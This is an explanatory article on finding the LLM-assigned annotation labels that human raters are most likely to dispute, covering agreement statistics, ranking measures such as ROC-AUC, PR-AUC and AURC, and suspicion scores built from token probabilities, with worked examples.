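# Finding the LLM-assigned labels that human raters are most likely to dispute

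## What is the problem, and why does an overall agreement figure not solve it?

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for product reviews. Much of social science relies on it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists content analysis, sentiment measurement and stance detection among its uses. For decades, people labelled texts by hand, or labelled enough of them to train a program to do the rest. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made labelling cheaper because they can follow written instructions without further training. An LLM that assigns each item one label from a fixed set is an LLM labeller. When the label is a rating of quality or difficulty, researchers usually call the model an LLM judge.

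Human checking of LLM labels has not kept pace with their use. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, making LLM judges more common than human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated the LLM's judgments against human ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on computational social science and found that a large fraction recommend LLM labelling without rigorous validation.

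Projects use LLMs to label text largely because of cost. An expert who needs one minute per text would take about four working weeks to label ten thousand texts, while an LLM does the job quickly and cheaply. The typical project therefore ends up with an LLM label on every item, human labels on a few hundred items or none, and a review budget, which is the number or share of items that people can still check. Human raters would dispute some of the LLM's labels, and the practical problem is to use the review budget on those.

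### Ranking labels by suspicion

Number the items from 1 to N. Let Lᵢ be the LLM's label for item i, and Hᵢ the label that a given human rater assigned, or would assign if someone asked. The disagreement indicator dᵢ is then

dᵢ = 1 if Lᵢ ≠ Hᵢ, and dᵢ = 0 if Lᵢ = Hᵢ.

The average of dᵢ over all items is the base rate of disagreement. For most items, dᵢ is unknown because nobody has collected Hᵢ. A suspicion score sᵢ is a number we can compute for each labelled item without human labels, and a higher value means that disagreement is thought more likely. Reviewers check the items with the highest scores first and stop when the budget runs out. Ehara (2026) sets this task for difficulty ratings in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, so that suspect ratings can be sent for re-rating.

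The task is to rank labels, not to correct them. A suspicion score doesn't propose a better label, and it need not be a probability, because doubling every score leaves the order of the reviewers' reading list unchanged. A value of dᵢ = 1 doesn't mean that the LLM is wrong, since the human may be wrong instead. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that the text and the coding rules may also allow both labels.

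Sentence difficulty is a good test case. The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) places learners on six levels, A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, from beginner to mastery. The levels describe what people can do with a language, so they do not apply directly to sentences. *CEFR-Based Sentence Difficulty Annotation and Assessment* (Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara, 2022) therefore assigns a sentence to a level if learners at that level can readily understand it. Its A1 example is "She had a beautiful necklace around her neck." Its B1 example is "Historically there have also been negative consequences," and its C1 example is a sentence about metal-carbon bonds in organometallic compounds.

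Two experienced teachers of English independently rated about 20,000 sentences for that corpus, CEFR-SP. They chose the same level for only 37.6% of the sentences, and levels one step apart for another 50.8%. Ehara had two open-weight LLMs, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, rate 10,004 English sentences on the same scale. Any difference from the human rater's level counts as a disagreement, so if the LLM rates the "negative consequences" sentence B1 and a teacher rates it B2, dᵢ is 1. A publisher with time to check 500 of the 10,004 ratings would want as many of those 500 as possible to be disputed.

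Annotation projects ordinarily find doubtful labels by having a second person label the same items and looking at where the two differ. A suspicion score ranks the labels without a second human rater. Checking whether high scores fall on disputed items still requires human labels for at least a sample, and a measure such as ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn disputed item ranks above a randomly drawn undisputed one. Ehara computed the scores without the teachers' ratings, then used those ratings to evaluate the scores. However, a project that tries five scores on its human sample and keeps the best has used human labels to choose its score, even though the formula contains none.

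### What kappa and alpha measure

Most projects that check their LLM's labels stop at one overall agreement figure. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for instance, an LLM judge labelled the full set of responses and an expert labelled a sample of 320. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 for one of the main labels. A second expert labelled 100 of the same responses and reached 0.54 with the first, so the LLM agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did.

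Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If Aₒ is the share of items on which they agree and Aₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case with 100 utterances, each of them either a statement or a request for information. Here are their counts, with one of their two coders recast as an LLM:

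| | LLM: statement | LLM: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Human: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so Aₒ is 0.70 and the base rate of disagreement is 0.30. The LLM chose "statement" 30% of the time and the human 40%. If each had picked labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

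Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs across all raters. It works with more than two raters, and mismatches can be weighted so that, on the CEFR scale, A1 against C2 counts as worse than B1 against B2. With all mismatches weighted equally, alpha for the table above is about 0.34.

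The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose 95% of the utterances were statements. Two raters guessing in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than guessing. Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern in four of the 14 political science tasks they replicated. In those four, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and their human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but alpha stayed below 0.45. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values across studies because kappa also depends on label frequencies.

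### The same kappa, different disputed items

An overall agreement figure is enough for some purposes. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between human and LLM labels on 350 randomly chosen cases, and uses this to support studying how the labels are distributed across a whole population of research papers. Mismatches in opposite directions can partly cancel in those totals. But an overall figure doesn't identify which label a reviewer should open next.

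Kappa depends only on the counts in the table, not on which utterances are in each cell. A set of 100 railway enquiries and a set of 100 hotel bookings could both have the counts above, and therefore the same kappa of 0.35, but differ in which utterances are disputed. In the railway set, the 30 disputed utterances might be exactly the 30 that callers phrased indirectly ("I was wondering about the late train"), while in the hotel set they might be scattered over utterances of every sort. A reviewer with time for 30 utterances could then find every disputed railway enquiry by reading the indirect ones, whereas 30 hotel bookings drawn at random would contain about nine disputed labels.

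In real data too, a high overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement on many of the items. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes four people who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a scale of 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall, which most researchers would accept. It was 0.794 for replies that addressed the user's question, but only 0.097, barely above chance, for the evasive, off-topic replies that made up 51% of the data. The raters gave most on-topic replies top marks and tended to give off-topic ones low marks, so the overall figure mainly reflected their ability to tell the two types apart. Artstein compares this to guessing the weights of elephants and mice, where two people can agree almost perfectly across all the animals without being able to tell which elephant is heavier.

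LLM judges show the same pattern. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a majority vote of LLMs with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Kim objects to the common practice of accepting the LLM once agreement passes some threshold and then discarding the human ratings, and proposes using those ratings to correct the overall estimate. In one of Kim's examples, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 LLM ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings, if the LLM predicts the human scores with an R² of 0.70.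 This method determines how many items people should rate, and roughly how many from each group, but not which individual labels are doubtful.

Computing agreement separately for each group of items, as Artstein recommends, narrows the search, but it requires human labels in every group and someone to identify the right groups beforehand. Even then, a reviewer who learns that the off-topic half is unreliable still faces hundreds of replies in no particular order.

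### Where a suspicion score can come from

The available signals fall into five families, and two technical ideas help in telling them apart.

An LLM writes its output in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. When rating a sentence, an LLM might put 0.98 on B1, or 0.55 on B1 and 0.40 on B2. The written answer can be B1 both times, although the second is much less certain. The label log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the label the LLM wrote, here about −0.02 and −0.60, and a lower value makes the label more suspect. Ehara's prompt calls for a single CEFR label and no explanation, so this number is easy to read off.

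An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Each sentence can be pictured as a point in space, with similar sentences close together. Sensible labels should fit this layout to some degree, so a C1 label on a sentence that sits among A2 sentences is worth checking. The embedding models Ehara tried all have fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the smaller of the two LLM judges has roughly 120 billion.

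The remaining families need only ordinary questions to an LLM. Researchers can ask it to rate its own confidence, as in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which averages ten self-ratings from 0 to 100 for each question. They can also give it the same item several times and count how often the answer changes, or they can bring in other models. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had pairs of LLMs transcribe entries from old French medical directories, accepted whatever both models wrote identically, and sent the conflicts to a person. This in effect gives each field a suspicion score with only two values, match or conflict. More than 85% of the 13,595 fields went through without human review.

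| Signal | What it needs | Can one compute it after labelling is finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Label log-probability | Access to the LLM's token probabilities; no extra calls | Only if someone saved the probabilities at the time |
| Stated confidence | A longer prompt, or one or more extra calls per item | Yes, while the same LLM is still available |
| Repeated runs | Several extra calls per item, with some randomness in the output | Yes, while the same LLM is still available |
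| Cross-model disagreement | At least one other LLM, and a call to it for every item | Yes |
| Fit between labels and an embedding space | Only the texts and their labels, plus a small embedding model | Yes, at any time |

The last column matters because many commercial services do not return token probabilities, and Ehara stresses that nobody can recover them later if they were not collected during labelling. That is a little too strict for open-weight models, since anyone who kept the exact model and prompt can run the items again, though this takes a second pass over the data. If a data set was labelled with a commercial model that has since been withdrawn, often only a spreadsheet of texts and labels survives. Another LLM can still label those texts, and the embedding check can run on the spreadsheet as it is.

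## How is a ranking of suspect labels scored?

The five families of signals usually rank the same labels differently. To find the most useful ranking, a project team marks each item in its human-labelled sample as disputed or undisputed, then checks how close the disputed items are to the top of each ranking. Several measures each summarize this in one number, and which ranking scores best can depend on the measure used.

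The ten items in this table run from most to least suspect. A human rater disputes the LLM's label at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Disputed so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share disputed so far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

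Let m be the number of disputed items (here 4), n the number of undisputed ones (6) and N the total. The base rate m/N is 0.40.

### Precision, recall and the areas under two curves

Precision at k is the share of the k most suspect items that are in fact disputed:

precision at k = (disputed items among the top k) / k.

Precision at 3 is therefore 2/3. Precision at k is the share of disputed labels among the k items a reviewer checks. It doesn't depend on the order within the top k or on anything ranked lower. Recall at k divides the same count by m instead of k, so recall at 3 is 2/4, meaning that a reviewer who checks three items finds half of the disputed labels. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), which tests methods for finding mistakes in labelled data, reports both figures for a reviewer who corrects the top 10% of the list.

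ROC-AUC needs no cutoff. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory. Going down the list one item at a time, plot the share of disputed items found so far (the true positive rate, which is the same thing as recall) against the share of undisputed items passed so far (the false positive rate). ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It also equals the share of all disputed–undisputed pairs in which the disputed item has the higher suspicion score:

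ROC-AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n).

In the example, the disputed items at ranks 1 and 2 each rank above all six undisputed items, the one at rank 4 ranks above five, and the one at rank 7 ranks above three. The disputed item therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives a score of 0.83. Every pair counts equally, wherever it falls in the list.

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Its usual estimate is average precision, which takes the precision at the rank of each disputed item and averages those values:

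average precision = (1/m) × Σ (precision at k), summed over the ranks k that hold a disputed item.

Here it is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4, which is also 0.83. The two areas match in this example only by coincidence.

Average precision treats the precision-recall curve as a staircase. Some programs join the points with straight lines instead, which is a mistake because precision does not change linearly as recall grows. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an extreme example with 433 positives among some 56,600 items and a single known point on the curve. Using straight lines gives an area of 0.50 instead of the 0.031 given by correct interpolation.

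### The same ranking with fewer disputed items

Replacing each undisputed item with ten copies in the same place lengthens the list to 64 items. The four disputed items are then at ranks 1, 2, 13 and 34.

| | Ten items | 64 items |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Precision at 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Precision at 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

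ROC-AUC doesn't move, because 200 of the 240 pairs are now in the right order and the proportion is as before. Average precision drops because ten undisputed items now stand in front of the third disputed one where there used to be one. The suspicion score is no worse at telling disputed from undisputed labels. It simply has more undisputed labels to keep out of the way. If π is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then at any cutoff

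precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

so the rarer the disputed items, the more each false alarm costs.

Precision at 3 is the same in both lists, but a reviewer picking three items at random would expect 40% of them to be disputed in the short list and 6% in the long one. The score is therefore 1.7 times what chance would give in the short list and almost 11 times in the long one. PR-AUC and precision at k mean little without the base rate. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes a standard image benchmark in which 90% of the test items count as anomalies, so random predictions reach a PR-AUC of 0.90. Labelling tasks can also have high base rates. The two CEFR-SP teachers differed on 62.4% of the sentences, so ranking one teacher's labels at random and checking them against the other's would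 give a PR-AUC of about 0.62.

The base rate is too low a benchmark for average precision in short lists. If four of ten items are disputed, the base rate is 0.40, but average precision has a mean of 0.53 over all possible orders, because a disputed item that lands on rank 1 by luck contributes a precision of 1.00. The gap shrinks as the list grows and is negligible with thousands of items.

### Sampling error

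Several of the embedding scores that Ehara tested produce a top-20 list in which all 20 items are disputed, but their true precision could be lower. If the true share of disputed items among labels with such high scores is p, the probability that all 20 are disputed is p²⁰, which is still about 2.4% at p = 0.83. A 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 therefore runs from about 0.83 to 1. The interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 0.56 to 0.94, so the two intervals overlap.

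For ROC-AUC there is a handy approximation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that ROC-AUC equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard test statistic for comparing two groups, divided by the number of pairs. The known variance of U for a score unrelated to the outcome then gives the standard error of ROC-AUC near chance:

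SE ≈ √( (m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n) ).

With four disputed and six undisputed items, the standard error is 0.20, so the example's ROC-AUC of 0.83 is only 1.7 standard errors above 0.5. A random ranking would do at least as well 5.7% of the time, in 12 of the 210 ways to place four disputed items in ten ranks. In a more realistic sample of 300 human-checked items, 60 of them disputed, the standard error is 0.042, so a worthless score could plausibly produce an ROC-AUC of 0.56. On 10,000 items, half of them disputed, the standard error is 0.006, and the same 0.56 is clearly better than chance, though still weak.

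The standard error of ROC-AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With a single disputed item, it stays near 0.29 however many undisputed items there are. Hermary and colleagues saw this effect when they scored random predictions 100 times at each base rate. The average ROC-AUC was 0.5 at every base rate, but the runs that scored above 0.5 exceeded it by an average of up to 0.25.

The formula holds only near 0.5 and assumes independent items. In other cases, the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Van Calster and colleagues do this for a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant, and get an ROC-AUC of 0.91 with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93 on 894 patients. If the items come in groups,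 such as sentences from the same document, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) recommends this, and also advises using identical draws when comparing two scores, so that both are computed on the same easy and hard samples.

### Tied scores

Many suspicion scores take only a few distinct values. Five repeated runs of an LLM can agree in only a few ways, and stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. Suppose the score in the example had two values, "high" for ranks 1 to 5 and "low" for ranks 6 to 10. Three of the five high items and one of the five low items are disputed.

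ROC-AUC counts each tied pair as half correct. Of the 24 pairs, twelve are in the right order, ten are tied and two are in the wrong order, so the score is 17/24, or 0.71. A program that puts the disputed items first within each tie would report 0.92, and one that puts them last would report 0.50. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) finds that plotting tools normally use either the average or the lower bound.

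For average precision, *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* takes in each block of tied items as a whole:

average precision = Σⱼ (eⱼ / m) × (Eⱼ / Nⱼ),

where eⱼ is the number of disputed items in block j, and Eⱼ and Nⱼ are the disputed items and all items down to the end of that block. The two-value score gets (3/4) × (3/5) + (1/4) × (4/10) = 0.55. A score that gives every item the same value gets exactly the base rate. Precision at 3 is not even well defined here, since three items out of the tied five could contain one, two or three disputed ones. The sensible figure is the average over random orders within the tie, which is 0.60.

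A ranking's PR-AUC can depend on the software that computes it. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) used ten popular tools to score one classifier that gave only a yes or no for each cell in a blood sample. They got six different PR-AUC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a prediction contest with 13 teams, the choice of tool and setting moved one team between first place and last. Most of the tools gave identical values for ROC-AUC. Chen and colleagues advise against linear interpolation and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and the method it uses.

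### Curves for the labels that nobody checks

Precision and recall describe the labels that go to a reviewer, but a project may care more about the rest, which enter the final data set unchecked. Risk–coverage curves, which come from the literature on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, describe these unchecked labels. Coverage is the share of items whose labels the project accepts without review, and selective risk is the share of accepted labels that are disputed. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, and AURC is the area under it, so lower is better.

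In the ten-item example, we accept items in order from least to most suspect. The risk is 0 for the first three items, 1/4 after the fourth (the disputed item at rank 7), and 4/10 after all ten. AURC, the average risk over the ten steps, is 0.19, compared with 0.40 for a random order. In the 64-item list, AURC falls to 0.016, mainly because a smaller share of its items is disputed. AURC therefore depends on the base rate too, but a lower base rate makes the score look better.

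It also weighs the list from the other end. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites AURC as a weighted average of errors. In terms of a suspicion ranking, a disputed item has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of the list that ranks as more suspect. The weight is 0.69 for an item in the middle of the list and 4.6 for one among the safest 1%. Average precision thus depends mostly on what stands at the suspect end, and AURC on the disputed labels that slipped into the safe end. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that a single such item can distort the result, and proposes dividing the accepted errors by all items instead of by accepted items only. The resulting area, AUGRC, works out as

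AUGRC = (1 − ROC-AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the LLM's overall accuracy, or here its agreement with the human rater. For one fixed set of labels a is a constant, so AUGRC sorts suspicion scores in exactly the same order as ROC-AUC.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a case where ROC-AUC and AURC diverge. It compares two ways to find an LLM's mistakes in reading fields such as dates and tax numbers from invoices. Using five repeated runs instead of token probabilities raised ROC-AUC from 0.705 to 0.744 but hardly improved AURC, which went from 0.145 to 0.138. The test set had only 267 fields, about 71 of them read incorrectly, so the standard error of each ROC-AUC is near 0.04 and the gain of 0.039 may also be noise.

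An accuracy–rejection curve shows the same information by plotting the accuracy of the accepted labels against the share sent back. A larger area under the curve (AUARC) is better. Ties affect this area too. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared five confidence measures on four data sets. Counting how often four repeated answers agree came first, at 0.808, when straight lines joined the points of the curve, but last, at 0.683, when a staircase did. Much of the difference probably arises at the right-hand edge, where accuracy is 1 by convention once the project has rejected everything. A straight line climbs towards that 1, although rejecting random items from the most confident block would not raise accuracy. Even the best of the five measures scored 0.734 on the staircase, not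 far above the 0.652 that random confidence values scored in the same test.

*LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2024) plots the share of wrong LLM labels found against the share of items reviewed. This may be the most natural curve for a project with a review budget. In the paper's example, an LLM labels the stance that tweets take on a topic and gets 75.6% right. Checking the least confident 20% of its labels finds about half of the wrong ones. In a set of 1,000 tweets, those 200 checks would find about 122 wrong labels, compared with about 49 for random checking and 200 for a perfect ranking. The area under the curve was 0.732. The maximum possible was 0.878, because even a perfect ranking has to go through 24.4% of the items to reach all the errors.

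### Calibration error measures something else

Some of the literature on LLM confidence reports calibration error instead of a ranking measure. A confidence score is calibrated if, among the labels given 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual figure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

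ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

A good ECE says almost nothing about ranking. If an LLM's labels agree with the human rater's 70% of the time, a score that reports 70% for every item has an ECE of zero and can't tell any two labels apart. The reverse also happens. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the tumour model's probabilities by 100 would make them absurd as probabilities and leave ROC-AUC and PR-AUC exactly as they were. Kumar's invoice system shows it in practice: recalibrating the scores cut ECE from 0.199 to 0.034, while ROC-AUC went from 0.928 to 0.926. (The method used, isotonic regression, maps the old scores onto a rising staircase. It cannot reverse the order of two items but can tie them, which would explain the small loss.)

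Choosing which label to review next requires only the ranking. Calibration is useful for estimating how many disputed labels remain among the accepted ones, or for setting a threshold in advance.

### Is PR-AUC better when disputed items are rare?

Many papers prefer precision–recall curves to ROC curves when negatives vastly outnumber positives. They often cite Davis and Goadrich, who argue that a large rise in false alarms then barely changes the false positive rate, so the ROC curve can look excellent while most of the alarms are false. Davis and Goadrich also prove that, for a fixed data set, one ranking's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in the ROC plot exactly when it does in the precision–recall plot. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) extends this result to risk–coverage curves for models of equal accuracy. So the measures can disagree about two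 suspicion scores only if the scores' curves cross.

When the curves do cross, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can give very different comparisons of two rankings. Davis and Goadrich construct two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One puts more than half of the positives at the top but ranks the rest poorly. Its ROC-AUC is 0.813, against 0.875 for the other, but its PR-AUC is 0.514, against 0.038. It is the better ranking for someone who has time to check only a dozen items, despite its lower ROC-AUC.

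Saito and Rehmsmeier used simulations and real data to argue that ROC curves can be misleading when positives are rare. At one cutoff, a simulated classifier correctly flags 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flags 160 of 1,000 negatives, so about three quarters of its flags are right. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve means 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the flags are right. They also retested programs for finding microRNA genes on a set of more than 13,500 candidates, of which 111 were real genes. The program with the best ROC-AUC, 0.886, had a PR-AUC of 0.054, while another with an ROC-AUC of 0.772 had a PR-AUC of 0.106.

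McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity is the wrong criterion. Let t be the suspicion score of a randomly drawn disputed item, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the cutoff at t, and F(t) the share of all items above that cutoff. Then

ROC-AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)] and PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)].

The formulas for average precision and ROC-AUC differ only in the constant 1 − π and the division by F(t), which makes false alarms near the top of the list count for more in average precision. In the ten-item example, swapping the items at ranks 3 and 4, so that the disputed one comes first, raises ROC-AUC from 0.83 to 0.875. Swapping those at ranks 6 and 7 instead raises it by the same amount. Average precision rises to 0.89 with the higher swap but only to 0.85 with the lower one. Whether one mistake should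 count for more than the other depends on how people will use the list, and this question can matter as much when half of the items are disputed as when few are.

McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim PR-AUC is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cite no source, and 135 cite only papers that never make the claim. Davis and Goadrich are most often miscited. They recommended looking at precision–recall curves but did not say the area under them was the better summary.

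Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) add in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that PR-AUC makes comparison between data sets nearly impossible. In their simulations, subtracting the base rate from PR-AUC or dividing PR-AUC by it doesn't remove the base rate's influence, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve. They suggest a partial ROC-AUC for people who care about the top of the list, computed only up to a false positive rate such as 0.1. Van Calster and colleagues also defend ROC-AUC but reject the partial version, because the tolerable false positive rate depends on how common the positives are.

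Researchers still disagree, and Hermary and colleagues say that no consensus has emerged in anomaly detection. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC-AUC because its task requires limiting the share of flagged items that are false alarms. That reason has more to do with how the results will be used than with how rare the positive class is, so it fits McDermott and colleagues' account better than the older rule.

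McDermott and colleagues' account seems right for disputed LLM labels, and it mostly favours measures that concentrate on the top of the list. Within a project, competing suspicion scores rank the same labels with the same base rate, so comparing their PR-AUC avoids the problem that arises across data sets. Checking a limited number of labels also resembles the case for which they recommend PR-AUC, where each false alarm wastes an expensive check. But if the number of checks is known, precision and recall at that number are more direct measures than the area under any curve. ROC-AUC remains the better choice for comparing results between data sets, or when nobody yet knows how many items people will check.

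They also warn that PR-AUC favours improvements within groups where positives are common. If raters dispute many labels on sarcastic posts and few on plain ones, a project that picks its score by PR-AUC may choose one that ranks labels well on sarcastic posts but poorly on plain ones.

### What to report

A report should state the base rate first, because readers can't interpret PR-AUC, precision at k or AURC without it. Ehara reports ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and precision at 20 for each method, but no base rate or intervals alongside them. Each figure should have an interval, either from a bootstrap or, for precision at k, from the binomial calculation used above for 20 out of 20. A random baseline is easy to produce by shuffling the list a thousand times and scoring each shuffle with the same software. This also exposes faulty handling of ties, because the average ROC-AUC of the shuffles should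 be 0.5.

A baseline that uses only the assigned label is less common and at least as important. Suppose that an LLM marks 200 of 1,000 posts as hateful and 800 as harmless, and that a human rater disputes 100 of the "hateful" labels and 40 of the "harmless" ones. Ranking every "hateful" label above every "harmless" one, without using the texts, gives an ROC-AUC of 0.80. A suspicion score that reaches 0.80 on these data may therefore reflect only that one label is less reliable than the other. Setting up this baseline requires human labels to establish which assigned label people dispute more often, and these should preferably come from a part of the sample kept out of the final test.

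An evaluation should give precision and recall at several values of k, including the number of items that people will check. Twenty items are only 0.2% of Ehara's sentences, and a publisher with time to check 500 needs the figures for k = 500.

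## What do the model's own token probabilities reveal?

When token probabilities are available, they are the suspicion signal that requires the least extra computation, because the LLM already computes them as it writes the label. Turning them into a score takes a few steps, and some of the choices involved affect the ranking.

### From raw scores to a label probability

At the point where the label is due, the LLM computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

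pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose an LLM is rating a sentence on the CEFR scale and each level is a single token. Softmax might give 0.44 to B1, 0.32 to B2, 0.024 to A2 and 0.016 to C1. These add up to only 0.80. The other 0.20 is on tokens that aren't labels, such as the first word of "Level B1" or a formatting mark.

That 0.20 is uncertainty about how to write the answer, not about how hard the sentence is. Renormalising over the allowed labels removes it:

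P(L) = p(L) / Σ p(L′), summed over all allowed labels L′.

B1 now gets 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55 and B2 gets 0.40, and the label log-probability rises from −0.82 to −0.60. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that renormalised probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than raw probabilities for every model and task they tried, improving ROC-AUC by up to 33.1%.

Many labels are longer than one token. An LLM may write "B1" as "B" followed by "1", and the probability of the label is then a product:

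P(B1) = P(B) × P(1 | B).

In the example, this is 0.95 × 0.58 = 0.55. The first token looks almost certain, and nearly all the doubt is in the second. A program that reads only the first token would miss that the LLM almost chose B2.

Label length also matters, because each extra token multiplies a label's probability by another number below 1. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared several remedies on label sets with up to 151 labels. One divides the summed log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Another renormalises wherever the allowed labels branch, so that after "very" the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" sum to 1. The choice made little difference to ranking. When the models answered in plain text, average ROC-AUC was between 0.754 and 0.764 under every rule. Replacing each label with a single letter avoids the length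 problem and kept ROC-AUC at 0.758, but average accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Skipping tokens where the label set allows only one continuation saved 88% to 96% of the decoding steps on the three largest label sets, with no real loss.

### Margin and entropy

The label log-probability ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Two other scores use it. The margin is the gap between the most probable label and the runner-up, either in probabilities or in log-probabilities, and a small margin makes a label suspect. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

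H = −Σ P(L) × ln P(L), summed over the allowed labels.

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and ln 6, or 1.79, when six labels share it equally. High entropy makes a label suspect. The LLM labels both sentences in this table B1, and the first is the one from the example above.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
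| Sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.31 |

The label log-probability is −0.60 in both rows, so it ranks the two sentences equally. The margin makes sentence 1 more suspect because B2 was a close second. Entropy makes sentence 2 more suspect because the LLM gave some probability to every level from A1 to C2. If the six levels are numbered 1 to 6 and a rater's choice followed these probabilities, the rater's label would differ from B1 by an average of 0.47 levels for sentence 1 and 0.63 levels for sentence 2. Entropy is therefore more useful than the margin when large mismatches are a concern.

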